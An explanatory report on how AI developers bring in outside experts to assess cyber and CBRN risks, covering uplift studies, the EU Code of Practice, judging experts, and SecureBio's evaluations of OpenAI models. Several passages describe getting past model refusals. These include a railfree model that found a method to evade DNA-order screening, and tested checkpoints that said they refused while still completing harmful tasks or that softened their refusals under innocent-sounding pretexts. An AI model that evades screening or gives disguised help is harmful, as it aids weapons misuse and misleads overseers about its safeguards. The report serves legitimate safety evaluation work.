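# How AI developers obtain outside expertise to assess cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks

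## What developers have to judge, and why they need outside experts

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Before releasing a model, they have to judge whether it could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Few of their staff have worked in any of those fields, so they hire, contract or borrow domain experts, who have professional knowledge of a relevant field such as virology or weapons physics. Some of these experts test models as individuals. Others work for outside evaluators, which are separate organisations that test models or review the developers' tests.

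Suppose a company employs several hundred machine-learning engineers and two virologists. During testing, its new model explains to a user why a cell culture keeps failing and what to change. The engineers can count how often the model answers and see whether a different phrasing draws out more detail, but they cannot tell whether the advice would work in the lab, whether it is in every undergraduate manual, or whether this step has ever stopped anybody. The virologists can answer some of these questions for the viruses they know, but a specialist in plant viruses may be little better placed than the engineers to assess advice about a human pathogen.

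The experts, in turn, may lack the skill of getting a model to do its best work. In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), an account of an early biology project, Anthropic estimated that domain specialists and language-model specialists would have to work together on a field for 100 hours or more before they understood what a model could do in it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says people who combine both skills remain scarce.

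Anthropic and its experts began with a threat model, which describes how harm might occur. They set out which information was dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate the model's answers would have to be and how often it would have to give correct ones. Accuracy matters because causing harm often takes many correct pieces of information in sequence. If a task had ten independent steps and a model had a 90% chance of giving the right advice on each, it would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it would do so about 90% of the time. This calculation is crude because a real user can retry a step or look it up elsewhere. But only someone who has done the work can judge whether a novice would notice an error in time.

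### Ability, willingness and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not it would normally do it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Evaluators therefore often ask for a helpful-only (or "railfree") model, which the developer has trained to answer every request. They also need to be careful about elicitation, the use of prompting, tools and effort to get a model's best performance, because a low score after careless elicitation is weak evidence of safety.

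Developers need something to compare a raw score with, such as the expert baseline, which is the score human experts get on the same test. Even a model that beats the experts may add little to what a malicious novice could find in textbooks and search engines, so the most important measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the resources they already had. In a small study Anthropic reported in March 2025, novices who had its latest model did somewhat better at weapons-related tasks than novices who had no model, but the best plan from the group with the model still contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

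In expert probing, a domain expert uses the model freely, follows up whatever looks promising, and then rates how much the model would help someone do harm. This can reveal abilities that nobody thought to include in a question set. But it depends on individual judgement, and Anthropic's experts in the 2025 work reached mixed conclusions about the same model.

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from giving dangerous help, and red teaming aimed at them is called safeguard testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI describes this as a continuing collaboration, not tied to a single launch, that covered both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Domain knowledge also helps in safeguard testing,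 since a chemist may know specialist wording that a filter's designers never considered.

Companies have used "red teaming" for nearly all of these activities. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, OpenAI also applied the term to open-ended probing and stress testing. It acknowledged that this departed from usage in cybersecurity and said it was looking for clearer words to avoid giving false assurance. The worry is reasonable, because a reader who learns only that experts "red-teamed" a model cannot tell whether they measured its ability or attacked its filters, and the two inform different decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, under most developers' safety frameworks, staff assess capability first. If the model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer has set in advance as the trigger for stronger safeguards, they add those safeguards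 and then test whether they work.

### Where the knowledge sits

Cyber expertise is the easiest to buy. Organizations pay private security firms to break into their systems, and the people who do this work move fairly freely between employers. A computer can also often check their answers by testing whether an exploit works on the target system.

Advice about biology is harder to check. Universities and public health laboratories hold most of the knowledge and publish much of it, but people learn practical skills from each other in the laboratory, such as how to recognize a contaminated culture or which shortcuts ruin a week's work. A test built from published papers can miss these skills entirely. Verifying a piece of laboratory advice may take weeks, and if it involves a dangerous organism, the experiment may be too risky to run.

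Industrial chemists understand how chemicals are produced, purchased and handled safely, but first-hand experience of chemical warfare agents is found mostly in state defence laboratories, because the Chemical Weapons Convention limits work on these agents to small quantities for permitted purposes such as protection. Classified state programmes hold the knowledge of nuclear weapon design, and their specialists may be unable to tell a company whether its model's answer was right.

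A developer can draw on its own staff, paid specialists (individual consultants, security firms, or nonprofits such as SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risk), government bodies and universities. Permanent staff know the model and can test it every week, but no company is likely to keep a full team for each field. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as one reason for using outside experts, and adds that developers may lack data as well as expertise in highly specialised or classified areas. Anthropic divided the work in this way in 2023, when it sought technical researchers who could build prototypes quickly for its own testing team and looked to national security communities for knowledge of the threats.

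### Missed dangers and false alarms

An assessment can miss a dangerous capability that a model has, or it can overestimate what the model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error a false negative and the second a false positive.

After a false negative, the company releases the model without the protections it would otherwise have added, and may learn of the mistake only when somebody exploits it. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take them back. A false alarm does less harm in each instance but affects far more people. The model refuses requests from vaccine researchers and hospital laboratories, a useful product comes out late, and people inside the company take the next warning less seriously.

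Testers without domain knowledge can overestimate or underestimate the risk a model poses. They may read a high score on general microbiology questions as a sign of danger, even if it has little to do with making a weapon. They may also leave the practical steps out of a test and so miss the help a model could give a novice.

Tests often don't show clearly whether a model is dangerous. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Those companies risked adding safeguards that weren't needed in order to avoid missing a real danger. That seems the right choice, because a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm, though it means that legitimate users face restrictions that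 more precise tests might have shown to be unnecessary.

### From GPT-4 to the first biosecurity project

OpenAI has used outside testers for its major releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. It began recruiting for GPT-4 in August 2022 and engaged more than 50 experts. Their fields included chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, but also law, education, economics and several others, so the number who knew about weapons was well below 50. One of the experts was Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, whose work the Financial Times covered in *OpenAI's red team* (2023).

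The experts tested early versions of GPT-4 that had few safety measures and later versions that had more. OpenAI left out the base model, the raw product of training on text, because domain experts had found it too awkward to use. In the weapons fields, testers put a chosen set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. Research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. The testers also found answers too vague to use, more errors in longer responses, and some popular misconceptions about radioactivity that a non-expert would probably have missed. The cybersecurity experts OpenAI had contracted found that the model could explain some software flaws but was poor at building exploits for them.

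This was a weak measurement of uplift because the testers were experts, whereas the worry was about novices, and they picked the questions themselves. OpenAI did not ask them to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse the model. It said openly that most of the testers it chose had advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, a selection that probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

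Anthropic's project, described in July 2023, covered only biological risks, but in greater depth. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours working with biosecurity experts. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement that applied to the public product, and learned to get past the model's refusals. They found that models sometimes produced accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level. This was rare in most of the areas they studied but more frequent in others, and larger models seemed to do better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious user's work compared with internet access alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but growing, and that the risk might become real within two to three years.

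Outsiders could not check this because Anthropic kept the details confidential. The forecast has held up moderately well. The precautionary releases of 2025 fell inside or close to its window, although a company's failure to rule out a danger is weaker support than evidence that the danger has arrived. As a result of the project, Anthropic changed its training methods, added filters to its public model, and used the experts' knowledge to build automated tests that it could run again on later models. Anthropic also called for new, impartial third parties to carry out national security evaluations. Paid experts working under a developer's direction could not fully replace such third parties.

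### What frameworks and the EU Code expect

Ahmad and colleagues list domain expertise and independent assessment as separate purposes of outside testing, and later rules reflect this distinction. A consultant who writes biology questions for a developer provides expertise, while an organisation that chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions also provides some reason to believe the result.

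Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and Anthropic has observed that every frontier developer's framework mentions biological risk. The role of outside testing in these frameworks is less settled. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessments by internal teams, which third parties may confirm, challenge with different methods, or supplement with missing expertise in what it calls appropriate contexts. The developer decides when to involve third parties and how deep their testing goes.

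The European Union expects more. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 offers one way to comply. The relevant part of the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists CBRN and cyber offence among the four risks that signatories must always consider. For these two, signatories must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than one they can already treat as a safe reference. They are also exempt if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified, but they must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception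 could matter a good deal in fields with very few experts, where developers need outside help because expertise is scarce but can be excused from using it for the same reason.

The Code requires evaluators to have significant domain expertise and skill at testing models. Developers must give them adequate time and access, including access to a helpful-only version of the model where appropriate. The drafters suggest at least 20 business days in most cases. Some earlier evaluations were much shorter. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and they argue that the Code is too vague about what counts as adequate access.

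The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

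The AI Office is still working out who counts as qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, from October 2026, concerns a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their expertise and their independence from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A further workshop, due in January 2027, will cover embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists open questions, including what additional qualifications these evaluators should have and how to judge the track record of an expert whose previous work is confidential.

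## How a company without the expertise can choose and check its experts

A developer that hires a biosecurity firm because it lacks biosecurity knowledge will struggle to tell whether the firm did good work. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that its quality is hard for the buyer to judge even after receiving it. Car repair is another example. A driver who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one was still sound, because the mechanic who diagnosed the fault also sold the repair, and the car runs either way.

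A developer that buys advice about weapons may never find out whether the advice was right. If a firm reports that a model is dangerous and the developer adds safeguards, a lack of attacks doesn't show whether the safeguards were needed. If the firm reports that the model is harmless, a lack of attacks is little evidence that the firm was right, because such attacks are very rare anyway.

People who buy credence goods usually rely on the seller's reputation, ask for a second opinion, or pay one firm for the diagnosis and another for the repair. Reputation is a poor guide where mistakes stay hidden, but a developer can use the other two methods.

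### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably trust one supposed expert more than another when the two disagree. A developer would face this problem if one biosecurity firm concluded that a new model would help a novice make a weapon and another concluded that it would not. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, third parties' assessments of them (including formal credentials), their interests, and their track records.

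The developer's engineers can't judge the technical core of either argument, such as whether beginners usually fail at a particular laboratory step. Goldman calls statements like this esoteric. But the engineers can check whether each firm tested the right version of the model and compared it with a search engine. They can also send each firm's report to the other and follow the exchange. If one firm answers every objection and the other leaves most unanswered, that is some evidence that the first has more expertise, even to a reader who can't assess the answers. Goldman warns that a polished debater can give the same impression, so the exchange is probably better held in writing.

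The developer might also ask more biologists and side with the majority. Goldman shows with a short calculation why this can mislead. Let H be the claim that the model gives dangerous help, and suppose reviewers X and Y both believe it. Their combined evidence multiplies the odds of H by

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)].

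Suppose two reviewers, X and Y, would each raise the alarm for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones when working alone. A developer who initially sees a 20% chance that a model is dangerous should raise that estimate to 50% after X's alarm, and to 80% if Y independently raises the alarm too. If Y merely repeats X's opinion, Y's alarm adds no evidence and the estimate should stay at 50%. It should also stay at 50% if Y follows X only some of the time, provided Y is as likely to follow a false alarm as a correct one.

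The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that an opinion can add something even if it isn't independent, for instance when the person who holds it was careful about whom to follow. Even so, five biosecurity consultants who agree may give a developer much weaker evidence than five independent opinions would, because the field is small and many of its specialists trained together and read the same reports.

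Credentials have the same weakness. In Goldman's account, they also rest on agreement, because an institution certifies people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts it considers basic. A doctorate in virology is good evidence that someone knows virology, weaker evidence that they know about weapons, and almost no evidence that they can test AI models well.

Interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A biosecurity firm that hopes for another contract may likewise prefer to reassure its client. It may also gain from alarm, which creates demand for more testing. Comparing two firms won't reveal a bias they share, and Goldman thinks shared biases, which can affect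 a whole discipline, are harder for outsiders to detect than individual ones.

He suggests that track records may be the layperson's best evidence. Few people can predict a solar eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. In biosecurity, the most important predictions are hard to check because they concern events that everyone is trying to prevent. A developer therefore needs experts to make smaller predictions that it can check within a year or two, such as how a model will score on a test or how many novices will complete a laboratory task. Researchers have now collected predictions of both kinds.

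### How well experts predicted the models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked them for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%.

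The institute then asked how thirteen hypothetical AI abilities would change that figure. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025.

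Of these 46 experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They knew the subject of the test well, but that gave them little idea of how fast language models were improving. The superforecasters expected a similar delay.

The risk figures are much harder to check than the dates. The chance of ten years passing without such an epidemic would be 97% if the annual risk were 0.3%, and 86% if it were 1.5%, so a decade without one would hardly distinguish the two estimates. Estimates of how much protective measures would reduce the risk are hard to check for the same reason. The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, falling to 0.4% if AI companies also added safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen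 customers and orders.

In a later survey, experts made the opposite mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks, with or without language models. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with models would complete all three tasks, but only 5.2% did. For novices without models, the forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%.

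The 17 virologists were furthest off. Their median forecast for the novices with models was 40%, while the superforecasters' was 16%. The groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than domain knowledge. The trial also used models from summer 2025, so we can infer little from its low success rate about models from late 2026.

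A model passed a difficult written test sooner than experts had predicted, but models helped beginners in the lab less than experts had expected. I doubt one correction factor would fix both errors. A developer is better off testing each new model than asking a panel to predict when models will become dangerous.

The second error may also affect expert probing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried their own biological scenarios on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. If experts tend to forget how hard laboratory work is for a beginner, as the virologists' forecasts suggest, they may overestimate how much the model would help a novice.

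### Experts who don't know how to test a model

An expert who cannot get a model's best work out of it will underestimate what it can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. On a test that asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI's researchers then trained a copy to stop refusing and to use a web browser, and gave it further training on specialist biology questions. That copy scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

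A biologist who had tried only the released model would have seen none of this ability. The extra training helped more on some tasks than on others, and the copy still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Few outside firms could have done this work, because it required infrastructure and technical skill that OpenAI says are uncommon outside the major AI companies. OpenAI instead asked outsiders to review its methods. Over several weeks it showed them the model's test outputs and explained the training, and it changed the final procedure in response to their recommendations. It published the suggestions it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. This division of labour is sensible, but such reviewers depend on the developer to show them everything that matters.

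### Hiring scientists who can question a contractor

Goldman assumed that the layperson lacked the time or ability to become an expert. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later philosophical paper, argues for giving up that problem. A company can also avoid it by hiring someone who already has expertise in the field.

An expert can assess another expert using their own knowledge of the subject, a method that Goldman, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, calls direct calibration. The first expert can then rely on colleagues who have passed this check to judge people in neighbouring fields. A staff virologist can ask a contractor why it considers one step a bottleneck and another trivial, and mix in a few questions to which they already know the answers. They can also notice when an expensive new test mostly covers undergraduate material.

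Developers have been recruiting such people. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (March 2026) reported on an Anthropic vacancy for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. According to The Jerusalem Post, candidates needed at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives, and knowledge of "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material. The salary was $245,000 to $285,000. Anthropic told the BBC, in a report republished by MyJoyOnline, that it had already created similar jobs in other sensitive areas.

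At the same time, OpenAI was advertising for a researcher in biological and chemical risks, for up to $455,000. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) gave the base salary for such a job at OpenAI as $295,000 to $445,000. The pay suggests that the company takes the work seriously and that qualified people are hard to find. Vacancies don't show how many people the companies hired, or whether a new specialist can delay a release.

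The company still has to choose its first specialist without a specialist's advice. Goldman suggests starting with the few people whose track records an outsider can verify, then giving some credit to those they trained or vouch for. This is practical, but it makes the experts less independent of one another. If the staff virologist came from the same laboratory as the contractor, or recommended the contractor, the virologist can help the developer understand the contractor's work but is only a partly independent check on it.

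### Checking the experts' answers

The easiest safeguard is to have several experts answer separately, before they see one another's views. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of epidemic risk converged into a much narrower range once participants had seen both the trial's results and each other's predictions. Some of that agreement reflected new evidence, but some may have been imitation, and the two are difficult to separate afterwards. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters who reviewed GovAI's finished report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gave median estimates similar to the author's. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their estimates before reading the report.

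Disagreement between experts is also useful, because it shows a company that a question is unsettled. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports mixed verdicts from biodefence experts. If Anthropic had hired only one of them, it would have received a clear answer without learning that other experts disagreed.

Where people grade a model's written answers, the developer can give the same answers to two graders and compare their marks. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading because graders who pass most answers will often agree by chance. Suppose each grader passes 90 answers out of 100. If each picked those 90 at random, they would still agree on about 82 answers. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this by dividing the gain over chance by the largest possible gain. If the graders agree on 86 answers, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22 on a scale where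 1 is perfect agreement. Such a poor score suggests that the marking instructions are vague or that one of the graders doesn't know the material. A high kappa would not rule out a mistake shared by both graders or an error in the answer key.

Human experts should also answer questions only in their own speciality. They did so for the Virology Capabilities Test, and *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access still averaged only 22.1%. If plant virologists had answered questions about human pathogens, the average would presumably have been lower, and a model could have reached "expert level" without knowing any more.

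The expert baseline also depends on how a developer combines the experts' results. Wallace and colleagues report a baseline of 80% on a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge, which they calculated by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. A group's answer can be more accurate than its members' individual answers. If five people each have a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 68% of the time. For a different test, on errors in laboratory procedures, the baseline is 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A claim that a model is "below the expert baseline" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the developer calculated that baseline.

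### A threshold drawn from twelve biologists

OpenAI used the 80th percentile again for a newer test called TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues asked PhD biologists to write out procedures they had used in the laboratory that could not be found online. The biologists then introduced errors and wrote questions about the results. They submitted more than 100 procedures, and OpenAI kept 52 after a round of checks between experts. Twelve other experts provided the human baseline on one question from each procedure, and OpenAI took the 80th percentile of their scores as its "indicator threshold" for models.

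With twelve people, the 80th percentile is between the third-best and fourth-best scores, and closer to the third-best by the usual formula. If the third-best biologist had dropped out, the threshold would have fallen to the fourth-best score.

The true 80th percentile is the score OpenAI would find if it could test every comparable biologist. A randomly chosen biologist has an 80% chance of scoring below it, so the chance that all twelve do is 0.8 to the power of 12, or about 7%. In that case, even the best score in the group is too low. The range from the sixth-best score to the best has about a 91% chance of containing the true value. Widening it to include all twelve scores raises this only to 93%, so a group of this size can't produce the usual 95% interval without an assumption about how scores are distributed.

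For example, suppose the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 points (both figures are invented). The true 80th percentile would be about 53%, but estimates from groups of twelve would mostly fall between 40% and 65%. Narrowing the margin to five points either side would take around 70 experts, and it would be hard to find that many virologists for one test.

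The model's score is uncertain too. Each of the 52 questions is worth nearly two points, and a different set of equally good questions could easily move a score near 50% by seven points. Some of this cancels out when comparing the model with the humans, because an easier set raises both scores.

The calculation also wrongly treats the twelve as a random sample. They came from virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering, with a minimum of one year of laboratory experience. If they answered questions outside their own fields, the threshold is probably lower than specialists in those fields would have set, so a model would cross it sooner.

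A threshold this rough can still identify a model that is far below or far above the experts. A developer could publish the interval along with the threshold and treat any model that scores inside the interval as having crossed the threshold, though some models would then get safeguards they don't need.

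## How a specialist evaluator tests a model for biological risk

A developer can ask outside biologists to test its model (which OpenAI calls independent evaluation), to criticise its own tests (methodology review), or to use the model and give an opinion (expert probing). In an independent evaluation, the outside team applies its own methods and draws its own conclusions. SecureBio has done several for OpenAI, and its reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are detailed enough to follow the work step by step. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected organisations in June 2026.

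### The contract and the model versions

The evaluator first signs a confidentiality agreement. In the excerpts OpenAI has published, the agreement covers the unreleased model, its outputs, the evaluator's findings and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI offers its assessors payment that does not depend on the results. SecureBio accepts payment for only some engagements.

SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the public release, and a "railfree" version with no safeguards. For GPT-5.5, it received something in between. From 2 to 9 April, it had access to two checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. OpenAI had switched off its system-level filters, the separate programs that block hazardous biology questions, but the checkpoints could still refuse because they had been trained to. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a railfree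 version, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

SecureBio chose the test methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with four sets of questions, two sets of multi-step tasks and a test of refusals, and three of its biologists held long conversations with the model. SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak the model.

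### How SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known set of questions is the Virology Capabilities Test, which it published with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The test measures how well a model can give the troubleshooting advice that virologists usually get from colleagues.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation developed its test questions. It recruited virologists, some of them at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, who had at least a year of graduate research and an average of just under six years' experience. Of these, 68 wrote more than 500 questions about problems from their own laboratories, often with a picture, asking what had gone wrong or what to do next. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio dropped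 questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, leaving 322, of which 221 include an image. It also excluded material it considered too hazardous.

The virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, probably partly because of the marking. In SecureBio's multiple-response format, a person must select all the correct statements to get the question right. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 75% of the time, the expert will get the whole question right only 24% of the time (0.75 to the power of 5). Someone who judges 88% of the statements correctly will score 53%, so a model can double the experts' score by being moderately better at each judgement.

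The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it had expected at identifying their field's consensus, and that models have learned that consensus from their training text. Another possibility is that some questions have more than one defensible answer. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key.

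All the techniques in the test are ones that laboratories use every day for beneficial research. A high score shows that a model can help someone who is stuck, whatever they are working on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a developer that ran the test itself, similarly says that the test measures risk-relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

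Scores from different reports are hard to compare because developers use different sets of questions. Beam's developer used only the 107 text questions of the 279 questions in one version, while OpenAI has its own set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio. SecureBio also withholds some questions from everyone outside the organisation. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the withheld ones, the shared ones may have been in its training data.

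### GPT-5.5's scores and the experts'

SecureBio ran its four question tests on the later of the two checkpoints.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Refused | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology experiments that have gone wrong | 52.0% | None | 22.1% on average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% | None | All scored lower |
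| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% | All scored lower |
| World-Class Biology | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | 4.9% | Under 15% |

The checkpoint beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions, both on World-Class Biology. On the virology test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had overtaken the median virologist in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the test. OpenAI's o3 later scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to beat all of them, and GPT-5.5 was the second.

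SecureBio reports the virology score with a margin of ±0.3 points. That margin is too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so it must reflect only how much the score varies when the same model repeats the same test.

Refusals complicate comparisons between models. A model that refuses 35 of 100 questions and gets 39 of the other 65 right scores 39% if refusals count as wrong answers and 60% if the evaluator leaves them out. SecureBio leaves them out when it compares models that refuse a lot, but the result can mislead if a model refuses mainly the hard questions or mainly the easy ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the human pathogen questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test. On one of its own tests, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. In this example, that would be 74%, the most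 the model could have scored.

GPT-5.6 Sol also beat every human expert. It scored about 54% on the virology test, 60% on molecular biology and 68% on World-Class Biology. SecureBio reports that the World-Class Biology score is about nine points higher than GPT-5.5's, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored around 59%, about six points more than the April checkpoint. The released model differed slightly from the checkpoint, and SecureBio may also have changed its setup, so a pre-release score is only an approximate guide to how the released model will perform.

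### Multi-step tasks, and refusals that contained answers

The question tests measure what a model knows. SecureBio also tests models as agents, which plan work, run software and correct themselves over many steps. ABC-Bench has three such tasks: designing DNA fragments that fit together, getting sequences past the screening software that DNA suppliers use, and writing code for a laboratory robot. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint did better than the median human expert but set no records. Some of its failures were trivial coding errors, such as wrong indentation, which a human user could have fixed immediately.

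A second set of tasks, called ABLE, covers nine steps in designing a protein with specialised biological AI tools. SecureBio had expert baselines for only three of these steps. The checkpoint refused most of the tasks so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability.

Many of these refusals still contained usable answers. On ABLE's planning task, the checkpoint declined to help in every run but still earned points, because it proposed a harmless alternative and worked through it in enough detail to meet many of the original task's criteria. In some runs of another task, it refused but then kept using the software and completed part or all of the work. On the DNA-screening task, it refused wholly or partly in 23% of runs, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer.

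An evaluator who counts statements of refusal will therefore overestimate how well a model protects against misuse. Leaving the refused runs out of the score also discards evidence of what the model can do.

The launch version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused the DNA-screening task outright, but the railfree version found a known method that got past one commercial screening algorithm in most attempts. SecureBio judged that a malicious user would find the method inconvenient in practice.

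### About 22 hours of conversation

Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours in total questioning the two GPT-5.5 checkpoints to find out how readily the model would answer high-risk questions and how much it knew. All three had PhDs, and together they had 36 years of laboratory experience.

The checkpoints usually discussed dangerous subjects in general terms and withheld practical detail. For example, they would not provide explicit protocols, but they did suggest search terms for finding existing ones. They sometimes refused less firmly when the user gave an innocent-sounding reason for asking. SecureBio thought this probably limited the help a novice would get, but that an experienced scientist might still benefit from advice on where a project was likely to stall and which direction to take.

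The scientists were impressed by the model's reasoning, although it misread some publications. In one case it kept defending a false conclusion until a tester pointed out the error, which a novice might have missed. Two of the three scientists also had trouble assessing the model's knowledge of their own fields in virology because it refused so many of their questions. A version without guardrails would have helped here as well.

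Anthropic estimated in 2023 that each field would take 100 hours or more. SecureBio's staff already knew earlier models well, so they presumably needed less time, but seven hours each is still short for subjects ranging from virus evolution to gut bacteria.

### The report and the deadline

OpenAI summarised SecureBio's findings in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, two weeks after the access ended. Most of the summary closely follows SecureBio's own report, including the warning that the model could help experts with sophisticated planning, but it leaves out the refusals that contained partial answers. It also describes the checkpoints' guardrails as stronger than those of the previous leading OpenAI model, whereas SecureBio wrote in its public report that their behaviour was consistent with that of earlier models such as GPT-5.4.

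The access period included at most six working days, while the EU Code suggests 20 for most cases. Automated tests fit into a week because a computer can run thousands of questions at once. Expert conversations take longer, and a week leaves little time to investigate a strange result, attempt serious jailbreaks or check a model's advice in a laboratory. The model may also change during or after the test, so SecureBio planned to repeat its evaluations on the released GPT-5.5.

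SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a somewhat longer schedule for a later OpenAI model. SecureBio gained access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. An early version with the system-level filters off rarely refused the DNA-screening task, unlike comparable versions of earlier models. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time. SecureBio received new launch candidates on 6 November and finished its report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

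In four days of access, SecureBio found a fault that OpenAI could fix before launch. The versions with full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection while another still worked. SecureBio found it quickly because it already had a test for that behaviour. A danger that nobody had written a test for would have been much harder to find in that time.

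### Testing the safeguards with BioTIER

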